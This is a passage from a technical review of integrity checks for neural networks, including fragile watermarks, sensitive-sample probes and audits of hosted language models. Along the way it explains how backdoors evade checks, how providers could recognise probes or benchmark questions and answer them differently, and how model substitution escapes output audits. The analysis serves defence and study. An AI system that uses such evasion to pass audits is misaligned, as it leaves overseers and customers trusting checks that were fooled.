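Retraining would also have broken a mark that used no transform. If Alice had hidden bits in the lowest digits of 1% of the weights, retraining would have scrambled about half of those bits too. The retraining tests therefore can't show that either scheme is better than a simpler one, and Abuadbba and colleagues didn't test a simpler mark. The transform is useful when only a few weights change, as in the noise and zeroed-output experiments.

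Fine-tuning doesn't always change marks hidden in transform coefficients. In *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that some frequency components of an image filter stay the same during fine-tuning if the layer's input contains only low frequencies. They find these components with a modified Fourier transform and hide an ownership mark in them. DeepiSign-G is unlikely to place its signature in such stable components by accident, because its keyed shuffle mixes weights from across the network before the transform.

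### Language models change fewer stored weights

The claim that retraining changes nearly every weight does not always hold for large language models. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after further training and counted the stored weights that were exactly the same. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, only 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights were unchanged. After reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones, 36% to 92% were unchanged. An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), had found at least 68.5% unchanged. Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the earlier paper's counting method, which used the same fixed tolerance for weights of all sizes.

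Many of the weights stay the same because of the 16-bit bfloat16 format. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), rounding removes any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 would have to change by about 0.00008, but in that paper's experiments reinforcement learning became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005. Training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy in which small changes add up, so the bfloat16 weight may change only after many steps. Rounding is only part of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to make its visible changes in the same parts of a given model, even with different training data and algorithms.

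A full run of reinforcement learning would still be easy to detect. In the most extreme case Zhu and colleagues measured, a model with 30 billion weights, 91.7% of the weights were unchanged. After a keyed shuffle, an average block of 2,048 weights would contain about 170 changed ones, and every block would almost certainly contain at least one. After only one batch, however, rounding could remove every change. The stored model would then be identical to the original, and a check would rightly pass it.

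These estimates only concern which weights change. A 16-bit format can't hold the five significant figures that DeepiSign-G keeps, so the scheme would have to be redesigned before anyone could run the experiment.

### Attacks and false alarms that the tests leave out

The attackers in these experiments retrained or edited the network without knowing about the mark or trying to preserve it. This is a reasonable first test, but a security mechanism also has to withstand attackers who have read the paper describing it. In their 2021 paper, Abuadbba and colleagues address deliberate attacks on the mark only by counting the keys and hiding places an attacker would have to search.

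Neither paper reports repeated trials of any attack. Abuadbba and colleagues could have measured a detection rate with little extra work by marking the same network with a hundred different keys and applying the same edit to each copy.

False alarms received even less attention. A check that rejected every model would have scored perfectly on the attacked networks, so only the intact networks provide evidence against false alarms. The 2024 tests included four: the three networks in the table and DenseNet161. All four had a bit error rate of 0%, but Abuadbba and colleagues don't describe converting them to another format, compressing them or loading them in different software before the check. Customers routinely do these things, and Bob will soon ignore a check that fails whenever he does them. The survey by Gao and colleagues describes one attempt to avoid this problem, a semi-fragile method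 by Yuan and colleagues that accepts pruning and quantization but rejects backdoors. However, that method checks the model's outputs instead of its weights.

### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while leaving the original weights alone. In the most common type, LoRA, a layer with weight matrix W computes

output = (W + BA) × input

where B and A are narrow matrices and training changes only these two. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has about 16.8 million weights. The smallest LoRA adapter, with a single column in B and a single row in A, has 8,192. Such a small adapter can still be powerful: Zhu and colleagues cite a report that found it could match full training in reinforcement learning.

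Neither DeepiSign paper tests this type of change. If Eve added an adapter, the result would depend on which parameters Bob's program reads. If it read the mark from the original weights, the bit error rate would be 0% even though the model behaved differently. If it collected every parameter in the running model, the adapter would make the list longer, which would change the keyed shuffle and garble the mark. A hash of the original model file would also miss the adapter, so Bob has to check everything his system loads. If Eve merged the adapter by adding BA to W and saving the result, she would change the weights directly, and the check should work as it does for other retraining.

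### No replication and no file hash

Searches found no independent replication of either set of experiments, and no tests of either scheme from 2025 or 2026. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from the group that designed the schemes, and the networks are small by current standards. This doesn't mean the results are wrong, and it would be surprising if the retraining results in particular failed to replicate.

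The closest recent work on language models is about robust marks, which don't help detect tampering. *AttestLLM* (2025) proposes signatures for models running on customers' devices and embeds them both before and after quantization so that compression doesn't destroy them. *SEAL* (2025) proves ownership by comparing secret bits with the internal values a model computes for chosen inputs.

The most obvious omission is a comparison with an ordinary hash of the model file. A cryptographic hash no longer matches after any change to the weights, which *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) mentions as a drawback for tracing a model's ancestry but which is what Bob needs. A hash would have detected every backdoor and fine-tuning attack described here, with no effect on accuracy. It might have missed only the swapped class names, if the list was in a separate file that nobody hashed.

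Abuadbba and colleagues say that reading the mark is much faster than testing a model's accuracy. That is surely true, but they give no times, and hashing is a more relevant comparison. In their survey, Gao and colleagues likewise call for better comparisons between white-box marks and cryptographic methods, and for a common benchmark. A fair comparison would also test the main advantage that designers claim for a hidden mark, which is that it stays with the model when a separate signature gets lost. Someone would have to pass marked models through the file formats, software and repositories that customers use, and count the marks that could still be read.

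## Security analysis: what a match and a mismatch establish

The attackers in these experiments all ignored the mark. Abuadbba and colleagues cite the size of the secret as evidence that the schemes would also withstand attackers who know about the mark. In 2021 they claimed 256-bit strength and about 10¹⁹⁴ possible arrangements of the hidden bits, and in 2024 they cited an AES-256 key. The 2021 figures don't follow from the design, and the 2024 prototype used a random-number generator too weak for such a key. All three claims also concern how hard it is to find the mark, whereas Bob needs to know how hard it is to change the model without breaking the mark.

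### Key strength in the 2021 scheme

The secret in the 2021 scheme is a 256-entry vector that Alice uses to compute the order in which she fills the coefficients. Every layer uses the same vector, starting at a different entry. According to Abuadbba and colleagues, an attacker would have to search 2²⁵⁶ possibilities to find the vector.

That would be right if each entry were one random bit. If the entries were random bytes, there would be 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible vectors, and if they were the numbers 1 to 256 in random order, about 2¹⁶⁸⁴. But in the published algorithm, Alice's program generates the vector from a seed, so there can't be more vectors than seeds. The paper doesn't give the seed's length. With a 32-bit seed, a common choice in ordinary software, there would be only 4.3 billion possibilities, which a computer could test in 50 days at a thousand per second.

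The second figure is a count of arrangements. For a layer of 4,096 weights, the wavelet coefficients form a matrix of 128 rows and 32 columns, and Abuadbba and colleagues calculate

T = Σ(i = 1 to 128) 128! × Σ(j = 16 to 32) 32! ≅ 8.07 × 10¹⁹⁴

The result can't be right, because 128! alone is about 3.9 × 10²¹⁵. Taken literally, the formula gives about 2.2 × 10²⁵⁴, and it is unclear why it adds 128! to itself 128 times. A more direct count would start from the 2,048 coefficients in the upper half of the sub-bands, which Alice could fill in 2,048! orders, or about 10⁵⁸⁹⁴.

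This larger number doesn't make the scheme any safer, because a given key always produces the same arrangement. A 256-bit key can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ arrangements, or about 10⁷⁷, and Eve can ignore all the others. The Python documentation's *random* page includes a similar warning about shuffling. A list of more than 2,080 items has more possible orders than Python's standard generator has steps before it repeats. With that generator, most orders of a long list, such as the roughly 11 million weights that DeepiSign-G shuffles, could never occur.

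### AES-256 and the Mersenne Twister

The DeepiSign-G algorithm that Abuadbba and colleagues describe has no encryption step. They say it uses an AES-256 key (a 256-bit key for the standard AES cipher) to prevent unauthorised people from reading the mark, but the key only supplies the seeds for shuffling the weights and choosing the hiding places. The prototype used the Mersenne Twister to choose those places.

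The Mersenne Twister is a good generator for simulations, but the Python documentation calls it "completely unsuitable for cryptographic purposes". OpenSSF, an industry group that publishes security guidance for open-source software, warns that anyone who knows or guesses the seed can predict the entire sequence. A long key doesn't help if the program reduces it to short seeds. Three independent 32-bit seeds would allow 2⁹⁶ combinations, which is far too many to search but many fewer than the 2²⁵⁶ possible values of a 256-bit key. If the program derived all three seeds from one 32-bit number, there would be only 4.3 billion combinations.

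OpenSSF also warns that attackers can easily work out the generator's internal state and predict its future output. This is probably harder with DeepiSign-G than with, say, web login tokens, because Eve sees only the marked weights, not the random numbers. The length of the seeds is the more obvious concern.

This would be easy to fix. Alice needs a generator that is repeatable with the key, so that Bob can reproduce her choice of hiding places, and unpredictable without it. She could use HMAC, a widely used message authentication code that *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (Sönmez Turan and Brandão, 2024) also describes as a building block for random-number generators. To place the fifth bit of the mark, for example, she could compute the HMAC of the number 5 with her key and convert the result to a position. The usual advice, given by OpenSSF, is to use Python's `secrets`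 module, which takes randomness from the operating system. That module is good for creating the key but not for choosing hiding places, because it cannot repeat a sequence on request.

This weakness is specific to the prototype. With a better generator, finding the hiding places by guessing the key would be infeasible.

### Why many hiding places don't rule out forgery

A large number of possible secrets doesn't guarantee security. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, but people can break it with pencil and paper by counting how often each letter occurs, without trying the keys one by one.

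Counting hiding places has the same limitation. In the 2021 paper, Abuadbba and colleagues define Eve's task as detecting the embedded secret. They take their method of analysis from Ibaida and Khalil's scheme for hiding patients' confidential information in heart recordings, where the main worry is that someone will read it. But a forger who wants Bob to accept an altered model succeeds if the bits he reads are still right, whether or not she can find or read them herself. Abuadbba and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the counts that breaking the scheme's confidentiality, integrity and authenticity is infeasible, although the counts are relevant to confidentiality and don't establish integrity or authenticity.

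A security proof for a message authentication code starts by defining what counts as a forgery, usually as a game:

1. Someone picks a secret key at random.
2. The attacker chooses as many messages as she likes and receives a valid code for each.
3. She wins if she can produce a valid code for a message she hasn't already asked about.

The code is unforgeable if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. Counting keys can't prove this, because the attacker may use any method, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The proof instead shows that any successful forger could be used to break a simpler component that cryptographers have studied for years and believe to be secure.

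HMAC hashes the message M together with a key, then hashes the result with the key again:

code = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ M))

Here K₀ is the key adjusted to the block size of the hash function H, opad and ipad are two fixed bit patterns, and ‖ means joining two strings. If the code has t bits and the attacker gets v attempts, then

chance of forgery ≤ v/2^t + ε

The first term is the chance of guessing a code, which is about 10⁻⁶⁸ with 256 bits and a billion attempts. The second term, ε, is the attacker's advantage in telling HMAC apart from a truly random function. It isn't zero, but cryptographers have good reason to think it is extremely small. The draft standard by Sönmez Turan and Brandão also limits the number of failed checks allowed with one key, which keeps v small.

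Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) give such a proof for a neural network in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, although they use it for a backdoor. The backdoor opens only when the input contains a message with a valid digital signature. To make a new input that opens it, an attacker who has seen many such inputs would have to sign a new message without the private key, which would mean forging a signature. The proof depends on the signature scheme being secure, but it covers every method of making such an input.

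Neither DeepiSign paper gives a proof of this kind, and one seems unlikely to work for the present designs because the hidden message doesn't depend on the weights, so many different models contain the same valid mark. Different models can also share a SHA-256 hash, since there are far more possible models than 256-bit hashes, but nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same hash. In DeepiSign-G, an edit to a single weight has roughly a 1-in-16 chance of leaving the mark intact by accident, and changes designed around the scheme may also leave the hidden bits intact. If Alice instead computed an HMAC over all the weights and stored it in reserved bits, the proof for HMAC would apply directly.

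### The shared key and disputes

Bob reads the mark with the same key that Alice used to write it, so he can also write marks. This does no harm while the two trust each other, and Abuadbba and colleagues assume that both are honest. But they also want Alice to be able to check the training data and parameters "in case of any dispute", when at least one side may be lying. In 2024, Abuadbba and colleagues also wrote that the hidden information would make vendors more accountable when a model makes poor decisions.

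Suppose a car drives through a stop sign. Bob gives the court a faulty model with a valid mark and says Alice delivered it that way. Alice produces a different model, also with a valid mark, and says she delivered that one. Either of them could have marked either model, so the court learns only that someone with the key marked each model. A broken mark wouldn't help either, because Bob could have damaged it after the accident to blame an intruder.

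Message authentication codes have the same limitation. Sönmez Turan and Brandão explain that the assurance these codes provide doesn't transfer to third parties, whereas the assurance from a digital signature does. Bob can't forge Alice's signature on a model, and the court can verify it, so Alice would find it difficult to deny having signed the model unless she could show that someone had stolen her private key. But the signature wouldn't prove that the car was running that model at the time.

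Hiding a digital signature inside the mark solves the problem only if the signature covers the weights, as it does when a vendor signs a whole model file. If Alice signs only the hidden message, Bob can read the message and its signature and write both into another model. In Ngo and colleagues' ownership watermark, only the owner has the signing key, and an outside auditor does the checking.

A shared key also becomes harder to manage as more people use it. If Alice gives the same key to a thousand customers, any of them can forge marks for all the others, and so can anyone who breaks into a single customer's computer. Alice could give each customer a separate key, but she would have to produce a thousand slightly different versions of the model.

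A secret key also needs distribution and secure storage, which weakens the objection that separate signatures need them. NIST's *Message Authentication Codes* page notes that sender and receivers must establish a secret key before they can use such a code. Bob can lose a key as easily as a signature, and without the key he can't read the mark. Copying a signature does no harm, because signatures, unlike the key, don't have to be secret. Bob only needs to be sure that the public key is really Alice's.

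### What a match supports

When the hidden message matches its hash, Bob can conclude that the weights have probably not changed since someone with the key marked them. This assumes that the key has stayed secret and that nobody designed a change to leave the mark intact.

How much a match should reassure him depends on the kind of change he is worried about. Let p be the probability of tampering before the check and m the probability that the check misses it. If intact models always pass, the probability of tampering after a match is

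pm / (pm + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 1%. Ordinary retraining almost never leaves a mark intact, so m is practically zero and Bob can rule out retraining after a match. For a random edit to one weight, m is about 1/16, and a match reduces the probability from 1% to 0.06%. If an attacker has stolen the key and can write a new mark after every change, m is 1 and the probability stays at 1% after a match.

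A match is good evidence that the mark was once written with this key. Random bits would match a 256-bit hash with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so Bob won't mistake an unmarked model for a marked one. But a copy of a marked model also contains the mark, so a match doesn't show who supplied it.

### What a match doesn't show

A match does not establish that the model was clean before marking. Alice might hire a contractor to train the network, accept it because it scores well on her test images, and then mark it. If she had marked the traffic-sign network from the BadNets experiment, the mark would have verified despite the backdoor. Abuadbba and colleagues include insiders who manipulate training data in their threat model, but the mark can detect this only if the retraining happens after embedding. Hiding a hash of the training data in the message doesn't help much unless an investigator has a trusted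 copy of the data for comparison, because a poisoned dataset also has a valid hash.

**A match does not establish that the model behaves safely.** An untampered model can still make mistakes. The marked film-review classifier had a bit error rate of 0% but an accuracy of 84.47%, so it misjudged nearly one review in six. Attackers can also alter a model's inputs, which, as Abuadbba and colleagues point out, doesn't poison the model itself. Small changes to an image, chosen to mislead a classifier, can produce a wrong answer even when the weights are exactly as Alice released them.

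A match does not establish that the model is the latest version. Suppose Alice discovers that version 1 of her sign detector fails at night and releases version 2. If Eve replaces version 2 with a copy of version 1, Bob will still find a valid mark. Security engineers call this a replay attack, and neither DeepiSign paper discusses it. Digital signatures have the same problem, because a signature on version 1 would also remain valid.

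Alice could include a version number in the message, since both schemes have plenty of room for one. Bob's program would then have to compare this number with the current one, because an old version number still matches its own hash. It would also need to get the current number from a source that Eve can't alter, or at least remember the highest number it has accepted and refuse anything lower. Changing the key with every release would work only if Bob reliably received the new key. If Eve blocked the update, he would keep checking version 1 with the old key, and it would still pass.

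A match does not establish that the checked copy is the one running. Bob might check the model file and load it into memory, where a Rowhammer attack later changes some weights. The file itself would still pass the next check. Software under Eve's control could also show the checker the marked file while running a different one, which hardware attestation is meant to address.

A match doesn't show that the code around the weights is intact. In the design by Ngo and colleagues, a separate piece of software checks each input for a valid signature and replaces the network's answer if it finds one, without changing the network itself. If Eve added such software to Bob's system, the mark in the weights would still verify, and tests on ordinary inputs would show nothing unusual.

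### What a mismatch shows

A mismatch shows that the weights Bob read differ from the ones Alice marked, provided he used the right key and settings. A wrong key garbles the mark as thoroughly as retraining does. Abuadbba and colleagues also warn that a badly chosen number of decimal places could corrupt a model that nobody has tampered with. Bob should therefore rule out a mistake in the check before he suspects tampering.

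Even a real change to the weights may be innocent. One of Bob's engineers might convert the model to a 16-bit format to save memory, which would scramble the hidden bits. Innocent changes can outnumber attacks. If attackers have altered ten of a thousand deployed copies and customers have converted another fifty, about sixty copies will fail the check, and five out of six failures will come from conversions.

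The mismatch doesn't identify who made the change either. If Alice's own staff fine-tuned the model for an update and forgot to mark it again, about half of the bits would be wrong, just as if Eve had retrained it. Access logs might identify the person.

A mismatch also doesn't show whether the change did any harm. The fine-tuning in the 2021 tests broke the mark but slightly improved accuracy. The bit error rate doesn't measure harm either. One batch of malicious retraining garbled nearly half of the face recogniser's hidden bits, although the backdoor didn't work yet. Zeroing the weights for the "Stop" class was far more dangerous, but it affected fewer blocks and garbled less than a twentieth of the bits.

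Bob still has to decide what to do when the check fails. Anyone who can write to the weights can easily break a fragile mark, so an attacker can disable a vehicle that refuses to drive after a failed check, even without knowing the key. An ordinary hash has the same weakness. A system that can't simply stop needs a trusted copy of the model to fall back on.

### When there is no mark

If Bob uses his key on a model that Alice never marked, he gets random bits and a failed hash check. A retrained model, a wrong key or a different model would give much the same result. The failure is significant only if Bob had good reason to expect a mark.

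Suppose Bob downloads one model from a vendor that marks all its releases and another from a university that marks none. A failed check is a serious warning for the vendor's model but meaningless for the university's. Bob therefore needs a reliable record of which models should have marks. If the only record is a description stored next to the model, Eve can replace the model with an unmarked one and edit the description to match.

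An attacker with the open-source original could probably tell easily whether a model has a mark, although Abuadbba and colleagues suggest this would be hard. Embedding rounds every coefficient and so slightly changes nearly every weight, so comparing the two files would immediately show differences. These differences might have another cause and wouldn't reveal the key, but Bob shouldn't rely on Eve being unaware of the mark.

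The table lists what Bob can conclude in each case.

| Result | What it supports | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Match, key still secret | The weights are probably unchanged since marking, unless someone designed a change around the mark | That the model was clean before marking, behaves safely, is the latest version or is the copy now running |
| Match, but someone has stolen the key | Someone with the key marked these weights, or a version of them | That Alice marked them, or that nobody has changed them since she did |
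| Match, in a dispute between Alice and Bob | One of the people with the key wrote the mark | Which of them wrote it, and which model Alice delivered |
| Mismatch, where Bob expects a mark | The weights differ from the marked ones, or the key or settings are wrong | Who changed them, why, and whether the change did any harm |
| Mismatch, where Bob has no reason to expect a mark | Nothing about tampering | Whether the model ever had a mark |

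## Tests that use only the model's outputs

A customer who uses a model through an online service can't read its weights, and asking the provider for a hash of them doesn't help. As He, Zhang and Lee (2018) pointed out in *VerIDeep*, a dishonest provider can keep the original, report its hash and serve a different model. The provider may do this to save money, because a smaller or compressed model costs less to run.

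The customer can still send the model chosen inputs and compare its answers with those Alice recorded from the original. Ordinary inputs rarely expose a backdoor, so researchers look for probes, which are inputs whose answers are likely to change if the weights change.

### Sensitive samples

He and colleagues find probes with calculus. Let W be the weights, Δ the changes Eve makes to them, and f(W, x) the model's output for input x. For small changes,

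f(W + Δ, x) ≈ f(W, x) + ∇f · Δ

where the gradient ∇f lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. Alice doesn't know Δ in advance, so she looks for an input that makes the gradient as large as possible overall:

S(x) = Σ (∂f_i/∂w_j)²

The sum runs over all outputs i and all weights j she wants to protect. She starts with an ordinary image and adjusts its pixels step by step to increase S, stopping before the image looks too different. She needs the weights to do this, but anyone can use the finished probe.

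In a network's last layer, the score for a class is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, so the gradient of the score is just the list of those outputs. Suppose three neurons output 2, 0 and 1, and Eve adds 0.01, 0.05 and 0.02 to their weights. The score changes by

2 × 0.01 + 0 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.02 = 0.04

The largest of the three edits has no effect because its neuron is inactive. He and colleagues therefore make many probes and choose a few that together activate as many neurons as possible. In one example, for a face recogniser, ten probes activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, about 80%. None of the ten would detect an edit confined to weights that multiply the outputs of the other neurons.

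The tests ran the probes through altered networks that returned only their top label. A test succeeded if at least one probe's label differed from the one the original network gave it.

| Change to the network | One probe | Two probes | Five probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recogniser | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 87.68% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as 100 km/h signs | 97.90% | 99.97% | 100% |
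| Weights compressed from 32 to 8 bits | 50.29% | 84.68% | 99.14% |

The probes are a large improvement over two ordinary images, which detected the first traffic-sign attack only 10.6% of the time. He and colleagues ran the face-recogniser test 10,000 times, but apparently on the same altered network with different selections of probes. The percentages therefore reflect luck in choosing probes and are little evidence of how well the test works across the range of possible attacks.

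An independent test in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) gave much lower figures. The test used 30 altered versions of each of nine image classifiers, made by methods that included fine-tuning, backdoors, flipped bits and pruning. The alterations changed the predicted label of a sensitive sample in 13.0% of cases, compared with 7.1% for ordinary images. At those rates, ten sensitive samples would detect about 75% of changes and ten ordinary images about 52%, if the results for each input were independent.

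He et al. also claim that false alarms are impossible, because an unchanged network always gives the same answer. This holds only if the provider's hardware and software reproduce the calculation closely enough. Rounding differences are most likely to change the answer when an input is nearly tied between two labels. A legitimate update also changes the answers, so Alice has to make new probes after each one.

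### Inputs near the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary is where two classes tie for the highest score. If a service returns only a label, a test detects a change to the weights only if the change moves the boundary past one of the test inputs, so it makes sense to choose inputs close to the boundary.

Yin, Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation*, train a second network, called a generator, to turn random numbers into such images. Alice picks a label for each of 100 images and trains the generator to minimise

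L = (error in producing the chosen labels) + a × (variance of the class probabilities)

The first term makes the classifier give each image its chosen label, and the second pushes the class probabilities closer together. Without the second term, the classifier gave one generated image a probability of 99.8% for a single class. With it, another image received 24.5% for one class and about 15% for each of five others, so a small change to the classifier could easily change the predicted class. Yin and colleagues say that they only query the classifier, although training a generator this way normally means tracing errors back through the classifier, which requires its weights.

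The test's sensitivity depends heavily on the weight a. Yin and colleagues retrained the last layer of a marked ResNet18 for 60 epochs. With a = 800, an average of 26% of the labels still matched, but with a = 1 none of the labels ever changed, so the test missed the retraining. On a dataset with 100 classes, 97% of the labels matched at the least sensitive point. Three wrong labels out of 100 are enough to fail the check, but someone who sent only ten of the images would have had a 73% chance of seeing no difference.

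*PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) presents probes designed for customers who don't trust the provider. Alice makes the probes with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. She adds noise to the code until the model labels the rebuilt image differently, then generates more images with about that much noise and keeps those that look natural. She needs only the model's answers to do this. A trusted server stores the images and gives each user a fresh set, so the provider can't learn the right answers from earlier checks.

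With five probes, Wang and colleagues detected every backdoor and every pruned model they tested. On CIFAR-10, one probe detected pruning 57% of the time and two detected it 98% of the time. Two independent probes would have reached about 82%, so the probes seem to complement each other. This may be because they lie on both sides of the decision boundary, so a shift in either direction changes the labels of some. In tests by Hoque and colleagues, the label of a PublicCheck probe changed in 29.4% of cases. At that rate, five independent probes would detect about 82% of changes.

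### DeepAuth: a signature trained into the weights

The probes described so far do not change the model. In *DeepAuth* (2022), Lao, Zhao and colleagues retrain the model slightly so that each customer's copy gives its own pattern of answers to a set of secret images, called key samples. Like the DeepiSign schemes, DeepAuth writes a signature into the weights, but the checker reads it from the model's outputs.

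Suppose Alice starts with a photograph of a deer:

1. She changes the pixels in small steps until the network calls the image a dog. She keeps only images that needed many steps, so that they are far from ordinary photographs.
2. She measures how unusual each image looks to the network. If H is the list of neuron outputs in a chosen layer, the score is √(HᵀA⁻¹H), where the matrix A summarises the same outputs for real images. She keeps the images with the highest scores, because changing the network's answers to them should disturb its normal work least.
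3. She adjusts each remaining image until the network's scores for "dog" and "deer" differ by less than 0.0005.
4. She picks ten key samples for this customer's copy, balanced across the classes.
5. She retrains the network to call each chosen image a deer. She also includes the image from one step earlier, still labelled as a deer, and the image from one step later, still labelled as a dog.
6. She records the finished network's labels for a set of key samples on a trusted server. To check a copy later, the server sends out the images and compares the answers.

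The neighbouring images in step 5 make the signature fragile. They keep the boundary just past the key sample, so another small change to the weights can move the boundary back across it. The designer of an ownership watermark would want the boundary to be far from the key sample.

Lao and colleagues made 1,024 different copies of a classifier for each of two datasets. The labels of all the chosen key samples changed as intended on MNIST, and at least 99.8% did on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, but on CIFAR-10, with the gentler training setting, 0.79% of the test images went from right to wrong, 0.79% from wrong to right, and 0.50% from one wrong answer to another. About one answer in fifty was therefore different, which matters to a customer whose safety tests covered the unmarked version.

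To measure detection, they simulated 1,000 backdoor attacks, each with a success rate above 95%. The DeepiSign papers don't include repeated trials of this kind. The table gives the share of backdoored models that still passed.

| Wrong labels tolerated | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| 20% | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 23.9% | 0.0% |
| 40% | 24.6% | 0.0% |

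If a backdoor had an even chance of changing each of ten labels independently, only one model in 1,024 would pass the strictest test. The pass rate on MNIST is about twenty times higher, so many key samples must have kept their labels or changed together. On CIFAR-10, the same assumption predicts that at least 17% of models would pass at the loosest setting, but none did, so the attacks must have changed well over half the labels. Zero misses in 1,000 trials is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.3%.

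Fine-tuning only the last layer also made every model fail the strictest test. On the larger ImageNet dataset, five epochs of fine-tuning removed the signature, but embedding it reduced accuracy by 0.92 to 1.57 percentage points, far more than either DeepiSign scheme did. Lao and colleagues conclude that the method works better on complex datasets, but this holds only for its fragility, not for its effect on accuracy.

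They describe this line of research as new, but Zhu, Wei and colleagues had already trained a network to give a fragile response to secret images in *Fragile Neural Network Watermarking with Trigger Image Set*. When Yin and colleagues tried that method on ResNet18, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 90.3%. *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* (Robinette, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to networks that produce images instead of labels. A secret input makes the network draw a particular pattern, such as a patch in the corner, and the pattern breaks when someone alters the weights. The paper reports outperforming its baselines by 94%, but those baselines were robust watermarks, which are meant to survive alterations.

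### Semi-fragile marks

A provider may prune a model for reasons the customer would accept. In *Semi-Fragile Neural Network Watermarking Based on Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore choose probes whose predicted labels should stay the same after ordinary processing but change after malicious tampering. Gao and colleagues, in their survey, call this method the first semi-fragile watermark for neural networks.

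In a second paper, *Semi-fragile neural network watermarking for content authentication and tampering localization* (2024), Yuan's group also hid location information in the probes and identified the altered part of the model with an average accuracy above 99.42%. According to Gao and colleagues, Yuan's group tested sensitivity by repeating the attack and counting how often a top label changed, and by continuing to fine-tune the model while monitoring its answers. These tests show that the probes can distinguish the particular kinds of change the group tried.

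It is less clear that the probes could distinguish well-intentioned changes from malicious ones. He et al. count compression as an attack if the customer paid for the full model, while Yuan's method would accept light compression. Wang et al. cite research in which compression itself introduces a backdoor. An attacker who knows which changes the probes tolerate could start by trying to tamper with the model through those changes.

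### When the provider recognises a probe

Output tests need much less access than white-box marks. The person running the check does not need the weights or the embedding key, and often needs only a few queries. However, the test covers only the weights that affect the answers to the probes, and the tester has to trust that those answers come from the model that serves everyone else. A provider that has kept the original model and can recognise a probe can answer it with the original while serving the altered model to ordinary users.

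Wang and colleagues hoped to prevent this by making their probes look natural, and He and colleagues by keeping theirs close to real images. To test whether that works, Hoque and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise the probes of five methods. They then calculated how many probes a customer would have to send to have a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels. The table shows three of the methods, including MiSentry, which limits how unusual the network's answers to its probes can look.

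| Test images | Labels changed by tampering | Recognised as probes | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive samples | 13.0% | 99.8% | 151,400 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 98.1% | 4,082 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 96.1% | 2,589 |
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | 1.2% | 221 |

Ordinary images are the better test once the provider knows the method used to make the probes. One exception was a provider that expected the wrong method. Its classifier, trained on MiSentry's probes, recognised only a quarter of PublicCheck's, so 66 PublicCheck probes were enough for the test.

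Part of the problem is unavoidable. If tampering changes the labels of probes with probability p and those of ordinary images with probability q, Hoque and colleagues prove that someone can tell the two apart with an average accuracy of at least

½(1 + p − q)

For sensitive samples this is only about 53%, so most of the near-perfect recognition comes from other traces of how the images were made. A better design might remove those traces. Hoque and colleagues tried their own method, but the labels of its probes changed in only 7.2% of cases, hardly more often than those of ordinary images.

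The figure of 221 ordinary images is also an average over many kinds of tampering. A careful backdoor changes far fewer answers on ordinary images, as in the digit experiment by Gu and colleagues. DeepAuth was not among the five methods, but its key samples are designed to be unlike real images, so a provider could probably recognise them too.

### Checking language-model services

Most work on language models has studied a cruder kind of cheating, in which the provider advertises one model and answers with a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes several ways of doing this that are hard to detect, including quantizing the model, using a different model for a random share of requests, and recognising benchmark questions so that the advertised model can answer them. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) likewise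 describes output-only checks as having limited robustness against realistic substitution.

Tampering is harder to detect from outputs because honest providers run the same model in different ways. A language model's word choice is partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random. Providers also add their own default instructions and penalties for repetition. These differences change the text without changing the weights, so comparing answers word for word would raise constant false alarms.

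*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that allows for these differences. The auditor sends 200 requests and scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. An unusual temperature shifts the scores of all the answers, whereas substituting another model for 10% of requests makes about 20 answers stand out. The audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. The calculation runs locally, so the auditor presumably needs a copy of the advertised model and can't test models whose weights are secret.

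Across 26 honest services, the test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When 10% of answers were substituted, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. This is a good result for such a small share, but one alarm is weak evidence of cheating. If 5% of services were cheating and the test performed at exactly those two rates, only about a third of its alarms would be correct. Repeating the audit on the services that failed would help.

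Substituting a different model is also a much larger change than the ones DeepiSign was built to detect. A service that ran the advertised model with a backdoor added would probably pass a test for substitution. Hoque and colleagues cite two methods, ESF and RESF, that extend sensitive probes to language models to detect such tampering. Neither was among the five methods they tested against a provider trying to recognise the probes.

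## Practice with deployed models: file signatures, format conversion and attestation

Vendors that sign their models use ordinary cryptography. NVIDIA and IBM sign the files of a released model and publish the signature as a separate file, leaving the weights unchanged. Anyone with the public key can check the signature and detect a change to even a single bit. The check also fails if someone converts the model to another format, and it works only on files the verifier can read. To check a model on someone else's machine, the verifier needs evidence from the hardware.

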